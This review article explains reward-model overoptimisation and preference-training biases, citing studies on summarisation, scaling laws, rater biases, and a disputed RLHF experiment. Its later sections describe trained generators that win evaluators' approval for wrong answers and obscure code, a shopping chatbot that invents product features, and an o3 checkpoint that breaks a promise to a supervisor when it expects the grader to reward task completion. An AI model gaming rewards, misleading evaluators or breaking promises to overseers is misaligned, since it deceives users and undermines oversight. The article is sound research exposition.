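*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used EEG recordings and trained a model that generated text. The recordings came from an existing dataset in which 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and counted the positive sentence as preferred. The labels came from an older collection of reviews, so "preference" here means how favourable a sentence is about a film. The readers' own preferences were not used, and a reader may well enjoy a witty negative sentence more than a bland positive one.

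A decoder built from the language model Llama 3 had to pick the positive sentence in each pair. It was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone and 82.9% with EEG data added. Replacing the EEG data with random noise lowered accuracy to 75.4%, which makes it less likely that the gain came only from having extra inputs. Still, most of the accuracy came from the text, and the participants had been trying to work out each sentence's sentiment as they read, which may have made the EEG signal unusually strong.

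Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train an older generator, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews. Its reviews became more positive, and were about as positive as those from a generator trained on human ratings. Training on the text-only decoder's choices worked about as well, so the result gives little reason to collect EEG for this task. A language model and a sentiment classifier, not people, judged the reviews.

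With more training pairs, the generator increasingly turned negative openings into praise. In one test, the prompt was the first ten words of a hostile review, "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us". The untrained generator continued sceptically, while the trained one completed the question, answered "Absolutely!" and praised the film. It had learned to be positive, as intended, but it contradicted the text it was supposed to continue. Measured by positivity alone, this would count as an improvement.

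### EEG as a signal to try again

EEG can also guide a single output while the user is looking at it. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with images instead of text, aiming to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as some patients with motor neurone disease.

Ten healthy participants viewed AI-generated images with the prompts that had produced them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The researchers trained a decoder on EEG from the two seconds that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to keep out signals from the movement. It identified the answer correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes images on which a participant gave two different answers, which are probably the hardest to decode.

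In the full system, an image that the decoder classifies as unsatisfactory goes to a language model, which criticises it and rewrites the prompt. The cycle repeats until the decoder detects satisfaction, up to five times. The share of images that satisfied participants rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator, and from 3% to 28% with the weaker Stable Diffusion XL. These shares come from a separate manual rating, so decoder errors could not inflate them.

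Even an imperfect decoder could be useful here. Suppose that 65% of all attempts are satisfactory, that later attempts are no better than the first, and that the decoder is right 80% of the time. It would correctly accept 0.65 × 0.8 = 52% of attempts and wrongly accept 0.35 × 0.2 = 7%, so about 88% of the accepted images would be satisfactory. But Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, so their results cannot rule out the possibility that rewriting every prompt several times without EEG would have brought a similar gain.

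The signal also indicates only that something is wrong, not what the language model should change. A user who can press a button or type a sentence can give better feedback with less equipment. Accuracy also varied between participants, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that decoding remains limited for people the decoder has not been calibrated on.

### Meta's TRIBE v2 and its use as a writing score

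Brain scanners are far too expensive for everyday editing, but a free encoding model can predict brain activity at almost no cost. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, which Meta has released publicly and which predicts fMRI activity across the brain from video, sound and language. The team built and tested it on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people. On one dataset, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with a group's average response, about twice that of the typical individual's recording.

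d'Ascoli and colleagues built TRIBE v2 so that neuroscientists could try out experiments on a computer before scanning anyone. Hobbyists and marketers found other uses for it. The creator of a free tool for search engine optimisation describes in *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model into a Free SEO Tool* how it gives an opening paragraph a "neural score" from 0 to 100 and offers AI rewrites. It can also generate 10 to 20 titles for a web page and score each one. Ethan (2026), in *Meta Built a Brain Simulator*, recommends rewriting and re-scoring a video script until every part passes a threshold. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a "Digital Twin" of the Brain* reports social media posts that promise to reveal whether an audience will ignore an advertisement.

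No controlled test seems to have shown that raising such a score improves a text or wins it more readers. The tool's labels, such as "Hook Strength" for activity in frontal areas, are its creator's interpretation of the predictions. According to the documentation of the Brain Encoding Response Generator, TRIBE v2 turns text into synthetic speech before making a prediction, so a paragraph's score reflects how people might respond to hearing it rather than reading it.

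The closest controlled test used video. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and compared the strength of the predicted brain response with the moments that viewers replayed most. After controlling for position in the video, they found a correlation of 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Soundtrack loudness had a similar correlation, 0.04. Videos with stronger predicted responses did not have more views or likes either, although all 48 were popular, which makes such a link harder to detect.

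At one point, a model trained on the predicted brain activity seemed to predict replays well, with a correlation of 0.47. Sahu and Pandey got the same correlation without any brain predictions, by using the average replay curve of the other videos. Viewers tend to replay similar points, such as the start, and the model had learned that shared pattern. Someone who checked a brain score against audience data without this comparison could easily conclude that the score worked.

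The test does not rule out every use of brain data. TRIBE v2's public predictions for the brain's surface leave out the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in reward. Earlier studies with real scans linked activity there to the later popularity of songs. Sahu and Pandey also suspect that training on many people's responses removes the individual differences that might predict behaviour. Both points are reasons to test other brain measures, but neither supports the scores that people already use to rewrite text.

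## Summaries optimised against a model of the raters

Researchers have tested reward models more thoroughly than brain scores. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against one reward model, weakening the KL penalty to optimise harder. Raters then compared the models' summaries with those Reddit users had written of their own posts.

With light optimisation against the reward model, the raters liked the summaries better than before. As optimisation increased, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the raters tended to like summaries less when the reward model scored them higher, even though it had been trained to predict their choices.

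Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from one heavily optimised model, whose KL divergence from the starting model was 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Most of the other examples follow the same template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something, followed by a run of question marks and a final plea such as "pls halp". Raters would not have written or wanted these summaries, though they still give the rough gist of each post.

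The pleas may exaggerate a feature that was useful in moderation. Many of the posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. Stiennon and colleagues tested two later reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, whose users are not asking for advice. They added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The smaller reward model scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time, and the larger one did so 25% of the time.

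Optimisation worked well when it stopped early enough. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The reward model was also a much better target than ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary. When the researchers used best-of-n selection with up to 2,048 summaries per post, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level if they selected by ROUGE than if they selected by the reward model.

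### The law of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can optimise before quality starts to fall. They measured the distance between the optimised generator and the starting one by d, the square root of the KL divergence. They took the root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With R for the gain in target score over the starting model, they found that

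best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues think that selecting for luck mostly lowers a, while b mostly reflects texts unlike any the reward model saw in training.

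Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. Under best-of-n selection the gain is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to selecting the best of about 147 texts by the formula log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Texts generated (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
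| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of ten texts already gives most of the available gain, and the decline after the peak is slow. Severe over-optimisation is hard to produce with best-of-n selection, which would need about 10¹⁰⁹ summaries per post to reach the KL divergence of 250 at which Stiennon and colleagues' model wrote "pls halp".

Reinforcement learning easily reaches such distances. With the same two constants, its curve would peak at d ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 400. But the fitted constants differ between the methods, and training can increase KL divergence through changes that affect neither score, so this does not mean that reinforcement learning is safer. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they plotted the target score against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

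"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and the formula still held when tested up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning must fail at very small distances from the initial model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in score. In the paper's experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did not improve the target score at a given distance, though the paper warns that this could depend on the settings used.

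The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh data would increase the gain. If a developer collects new comparisons and trains a new reward model for each of k equal stages of optimisation, the gain rises by b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, four stages would raise it from 4.2 to 7.7. Gao and colleagues derived this estimate by assuming that a and b stay the same at every stage, and they did not test it.

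### The "gold" standard was a model

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of all human judges, because fitting the curves would have taken a huge number of human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then measured how the gold model scored the optimised text.

The law therefore describes how far one reward model's scores drift from another's. Human raters contradict each other, but the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring text as better. Both models also had the same design, so they may share errors that people would notice. And if raters choose answers that only look right, the gold model has learned to do so too. Gao and colleagues call this last problem the main limitation of their work. Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with real raters supports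 the rise and fall, but it is too small to test the formulas.

Later research has mostly confirmed the law using other models in place of the raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods. The formula fitted well, but GPT-4 judged the outputs instead of human raters.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the first part of the curve. They treat the quality of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method of choosing among them can gain more than

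σ√(2K),

where K is the KL divergence. Since √K is Gao and colleagues' d, this is a straight line in d with a slope of at most 1.41σ. A second limit depends on M, the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and grows only with the square root of log M. If the gain is proportional to that root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by just 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this second limit with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variance in peak scores. A curve in log M without the root fitted almost as well, so the experiment is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. They left testing with human preferences to future work.

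In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, gave more weight to those with high proxy scores, and calculated how the average human rating changed. They show that when the reweighting is slight, the gain has the form a·d + B·d², which matches the best-of-n law if B is negative. Measured in standard deviations of human-rated quality, a is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, so a = 1 would mean a correlation of about 0.71.

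With constants estimated from 30% of the texts, the formula predicted the gains on the remaining 70% better than a straight line in d. But Choi and colleagues tested KL divergences only up to 0.10, less than the 0.19 produced by picking the better of two texts. Their result supports the law with human raters at these small divergences, and they make no claim about larger ones. Nobody in this line of research has yet measured the whole curve with human raters.

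### Length, formatting and confidence

Optimisation exaggerates whatever raises the score, so a mild bias in raters' choices can become a conspicuous pattern in the generator's text. Length is the clearest example. OpenAI reports in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* that its raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that its models ended up writing the longest ones allowed.

The reward model favoured longer summaries more than the raters did. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other people and the reward model choose between the old and new versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the reward model each chose the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model chose it 66% of the time.

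To find out how much of the models' success was due to length, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted raters' choices from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the best model's win rate against Reddit users' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size that had only imitated human summaries. Most of the improvement was therefore real, at least as raters judged it. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbot answers, adjusts its votes for style in a similar way.

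Researchers have since found other biases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Singhal and colleagues that attributes much of the measured gain from preference training to response length, and a 2025 paper by Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues that found raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. Reward models can also learn odder biases by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to score responses containing apologies highly.

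An assertive tone is more dangerous than needless lists or bold text, because it can lead people to believe factual errors and act on them. In the 2023 paper *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive.

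Developers usually correct these biases one at a time, but this does not always work. In the 2024 experiments with DPO and similar methods, correcting for length in the training objective did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training has also spread the phrase "X rather than Y" as a way to announce what a work does not do. They had grown tired of it while reviewing papers on language technology, and counted its uses in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per thousand words. When they gave GPT-6-sol the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and asked it to write the rest, it used the phrase 18 times as often as the original authors had.

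Two of the researchers then judged 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses and 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying, while the other found 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses. They seldom objected to the same sentence (kappa 0.18). But an average 2026 paper contains eight uses, so the researchers estimate that about half of these papers contain at least one that annoys a given judge. Both judges expected the newer uses to annoy them more, which may have made them more sensitive to the phrase in general, though it could not affect their verdicts on particular sentences.

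Zamaraeva and colleagues tested the link with preference training using four public collections of paired responses. They estimated how the phrase changed a response's odds of being preferred, controlling for length.

| Collection | Who judged | Change in the odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | × 1.37 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | × 1.24 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | × 1.09 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | × 0.99 (no clear effect) |

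The largest of these effects would raise a response's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 58%. Responses with the phrase may also have been better in other ways, such as drawing finer distinctions, so the researchers ran a more controlled test on 424 sentences from the papers. Four reward models scored each sentence with and without its "rather than" clause, and gave the full version the higher score 76% to 89% of the time. Part of this difference was due to length, but the original still scored higher 67% to 71% of the time when compared with a version containing a different clause of the same length.

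The most direct test went against the theory. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. In papers written from 2026 abstracts, the version trained to imitate good answers used the phrase 0.44 times per thousand words, compared with 0.22 for the version after preference training and 0.21 for the final version. These rates are based on few uses in short papers, but they give no sign that preference training made the phrase more common. The models that use it heavily are recent commercial ones, whose preference data are not public.

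The rise of the phrase is therefore well established, but its cause is still a conjecture, as Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge. Their proposed mechanism is plausible. A rater who sees the phrase once in a chatbot's answer may take it as a sign of care. Readers get irritated when they see it eight times in one paper and again in the next, and raters who compare two single answers don't encounter that repetition.

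### Whether a better reward model solves the problem

Some of these failures seem to come from small or poorly trained reward models, and improving the models helps. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models have a smaller b, so optimisation can go further before quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy from doubling the size of the reward model and about 1.1 from doubling the training data.

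A larger reward model can still fail where a smaller one succeeds, and a generator can exploit even one such weakness. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model was much better than their smaller one at rejecting the pointless "What should I do?", but worse at choosing between a post's title and the same title repeated twice. The smaller model preferred the single title 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%.

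A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is also an unreliable guide to how well it will train a generator. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story generators with judges of five sizes. Each judge was a language model that compared two stories and named the better one. The gold standard was a larger model trained on LitBench's Reddit votes. Larger judges generally led to better-rated stories, even when the judge was already bigger than the generator.

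Some of the judges wrote out their reasoning before each verdict, and others answered at once. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories, but training with the judges that answered at once produced the better-rated generator in seven of eight comparisons. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79% to 82% but made it worse for training a generator. A test on human-written stories does not show how well a judge will assess the strange stories that a generator produces when it is trained to maximise that judge's score.

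The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than the general point. The gold model also answered at once and belonged to the same model family, so it may have favoured judges like itself. No people read the stories, and when Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs, it chose the story from the side trained by the quick judges 42 times, which is close to chance.

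People might have noticed a flaw that the gold score missed, such as repetition across outputs. In one experiment, 94% of the stories from the generator that the quick judge rated highest had the same opening line, although they answered different prompts. The judge compared each story with only one rival at a time, so the repetition didn't lower the story's rating, just as a single "rather than" doesn't lower the rating of a chatbot's answer.

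Even a perfect predictor of the raters' choices would overrate long outputs and confident mistakes, as the raters do, and would reward a generator for convincing evaluators that a wrong answer is right. Combining several reward models helps only where their errors differ, and models trained on the same raters' choices will share the raters' errors. Some of the remaining problems require asking the raters a different question. For example, showing them twenty stories from one generator together would reveal a shared opening line, which no comparison of two stories for the same prompt could do.

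## An experiment on misleading human evaluators, and its reanalysis

The heavily optimised summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published were obviously bad, with phrases such as "pls halp". Optimisation does more harm if it produces errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF produces such errors and concluded that it does. Another team later found serious problems in how the generators were trained, and the two groups still disagree about what the results mean.

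### Correctness, approval and reward

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities. Correctness is whether an output is right, as established by careful checks without a time limit. Human approval is whether a person with limited time accepts the output as right. The training reward is the automatic score that RLHF increases. It is a proxy for approval, which is a proxy for correctness.

If the reward has a flaw that human evaluators share, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, reward and approval can both rise while correctness stays the same. Developers who read a few outputs may not notice this, because they can make the same mistakes as the evaluators.

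Earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether standard training would make a model mislead people without anyone intending it. Much of the later dispute is about whether their training was standard.

### How the experiment worked

In the story task, the generator received a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and two possible answers. It had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program that solved a stated problem. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

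Wen and colleagues trained the story generator separately with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these stories, and the other was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers first watched evaluators work. The evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. It correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

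For the story task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per item, with the story on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. In both tasks, the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the generator before or after RLHF. They stated their confidence that each output was right, and any figure above 50% counted as approval.

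### What changed after training

RLHF raised approval in all three set-ups but barely changed correctness.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Evaluator false positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
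| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluator false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. Of every 100 wrong answers about stories, evaluators accepted 41 before the generator's training with the task-specific reward model and 65 after. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

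Accepting more programs raises approval, but it raises the error rate only if those programs are wrong, and lowers it if they are right. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, while correctness hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, the error rate rose much more than approval, to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, so evaluators must also have rejected more right answers.

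A few gullible evaluators could not have produced these results, because the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two story set-ups and for 90% of those in programming. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained generator (558 seconds against 540).

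Wen and colleagues also trained generators with correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the original increase came from what the rewards measured rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### How wrong outputs won approval

The evaluators explained their verdicts in writing, which gives some idea of what persuaded them. In the story task, the generator invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. On a question about moving funds to open-access journals, the untrained generator defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. The trained one supplied economic statistics attributed to named researchers, and the evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics".

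The trained generator also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to dismiss because an evaluator who looks them up will find them. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the untrained generator, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, giving evaluators an easy reason to reject it.

In programming, wrong programs from the trained generator could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained generator typically failed the first. In one case, the trained generator's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test its evaluator tried. The untrained generator's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions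 and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. A generator that is rewarded for passing two easy tests gets no extra reward for handling the hard cases, and evaluators who write easy tests will miss its failures on those cases.

### What the reanalysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, wanted to build on this work and first reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained generators chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A generator whose answers depended on the stories would not do that, so they examined the code.

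They found that the program cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In about 88% of cases it did not. If the generator could answer the other 12% and had to guess between two options on the rest, its accuracy would be about 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%. Its accuracy before training was about 52%, so training had almost no room to improve correctness.

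The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the generator's argument, but none of the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. A table in an appendix to the original paper omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the generator's inputs, even though the generator received part of it. A reader therefore could not have identified the problem from the table.

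Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the generator and the reward model. This required a newer generator, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not process such long texts. They also changed the prompts so that the generator reasoned before answering and the reward model could distinguish exact quotations from invented ones. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

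To separate the effect of the stories from those of the other changes, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story from the reward model's input and again gave the generator a shortened version. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the missing text had prevented the original generator from learning to answer correctly.

The same test also weakens Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). The reward hacking did not reappear when they removed the text again, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it. They also count only cases in which the reward rises and accuracy falls. This excludes a generator that learns to raise its reward while its accuracy stays at chance, even though it has not become any better at the task.

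The reanalysis repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not include a new human evaluation. It therefore shows that the generator can become more accurate, but not whether its remaining errors have become easier to spot. At 72% accuracy, 28 of every 100 answers are still wrong. If evaluators accepted 70% of those, as in the original experiment, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100. They would have accepted about 22 from the original generator before training and 35 after it. Training could therefore make each wrong answer more convincing while reducing the total number of wrong answers that evaluators accept.

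The programming task had a milder form of the same problem. The generator could write at most 384 tokens, and roughly a third of the problem descriptions exceeded its input limit. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they did not retrain the generator to test this.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the experiment to have flawed supervision. They said they had not instructed the generator to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly. They argued that a hackable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, since human preference models are hackable as well. They also defended the two features that the reanalysis criticised. They argued that a reward model without the story resembles real judges, who lack the time to check long documents. They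 added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

The point about time is a good one. A 5,000-token story has about 3,800 words. Native speakers averaged 193 milliseconds per word on *Guardian* articles, and at that speed the story would take about 12 minutes to read, so an evaluator with three minutes could read about a quarter of it. But the reward model was a poorer judge than the people it was supposed to represent, because it could not look up a suspicious quotation, as even a hurried person can.

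The defence of shortened stories is less convincing. A company may well have to limit the length of its training texts, but it would have little reason to keep questions whose answers it had cut out. The original paper also described its training as a standard procedure without mentioning the shortened stories. Readers would have assumed that the generator could have learned to answer correctly but learned to persuade instead, when in most cases the answer was missing from the text it was given.

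### Whether the evaluator can see the evidence

The reply cites an earlier study in which human judges also had no access to the story, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). That study used questions from the same collection but gave its judges different help, using a program to mark every quotation that matched the story exactly and instructing judges to trust only those.

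Without help, the human judges were right 60% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 78% when they talked with one AI adviser, which the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half. With a debate between two advisers arguing for opposite answers, it was 88%. People who can read the story without a time limit score at least 89%, so the debate closed most of the gap between them and the unaided judges.

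Khan and colleagues also used best-of-n selection to make the advisers more persuasive, this time with language models as judges. More persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate, mainly because those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones. In debates, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. An opponent has a reason to present the passage that a one-sided argument leaves out. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the generator had no opponent, like a single adviser, so these results would predict a rise in false positives.

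Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the generator had all the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A language model played the shopper and judged the conversations during training. It judged one chatbot's conversations right after the purchase decision, and the other's only after learning how the purchase had turned out.

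The chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other and rate it out of five twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. They also scored how well each shopper had done, giving 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for buying a suitable one, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

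| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Shopper's actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots would have looked equally good on first ratings alone, but shoppers who used the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The first chatbot had the correct table throughout, so missing information cannot explain its false claims. However, a model acted as the judge during training, and the shoppers could not check claims before their first rating, so the experiment shows what can happen when people depend entirely on the chatbot.

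Together these studies support the conclusion that training on approval can make wrong outputs more convincing when the judge cannot check them, which is a narrower claim than the original paper's title suggests. How often this happens in commercial RLHF remains unknown, and the percentages from the story task are a poor guide because the set-up left the generator little to learn except persuasion. The evidence from the programming task is stronger. The reward there came from running the code, the evaluators could run it too, and the generator exploited the kinds of error that both missed. But the researchers had designed the reward to miss what evaluators miss, and a developer who ran many hard tests would catch many of these errors.

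### Models that track what a grader wants

In these experiments, training may have strengthened whatever behaviour scored highly, without the generator representing who or what was scoring it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied models that do take the scorer into account. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

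A grader here is an automated process that scores outputs, such as a reward model, a set of program tests or a monitor. A human rater's judgement may reach the model only through a reward model. Graders and human raters can apply different standards, so a model that has learned to score well with its grader may disappoint the people it is meant to serve.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain behaviour and that the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

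grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the grader wants the opposite.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents need to describe a conflict between the two because, if they described only the grader's preference, a model might adopt the behaviour on the assumption that users wanted it too.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. At an early stage of training, it broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage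 points to 78.

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished changed little, because the model had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents.

The results were similar for coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late model followed the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those three instead, the gap changed much less, so the late model was not simply more obedient to everyone. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks but mixed on others.

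Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, possibly because the original model already leaned that way. The method therefore seems better at showing how a model changes during training than at measuring exactly how much it favours each party.

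This study had no human raters, so it is not evidence that o3 learned to mislead people, but it is a reason to be cautious about good test results. A model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty may behave differently when it expects something else. More human raters would not reveal this if they all judged outputs from the same test, because those outputs would be honest.

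## Chatbot Arena: rankings from public votes

One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' story task was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by visitors' preferences. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Developers cite its ranking widely, so they have a strong reason to optimise for the votes.

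### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, chosen by the site and labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among the site's voters, describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation should not affect the result.

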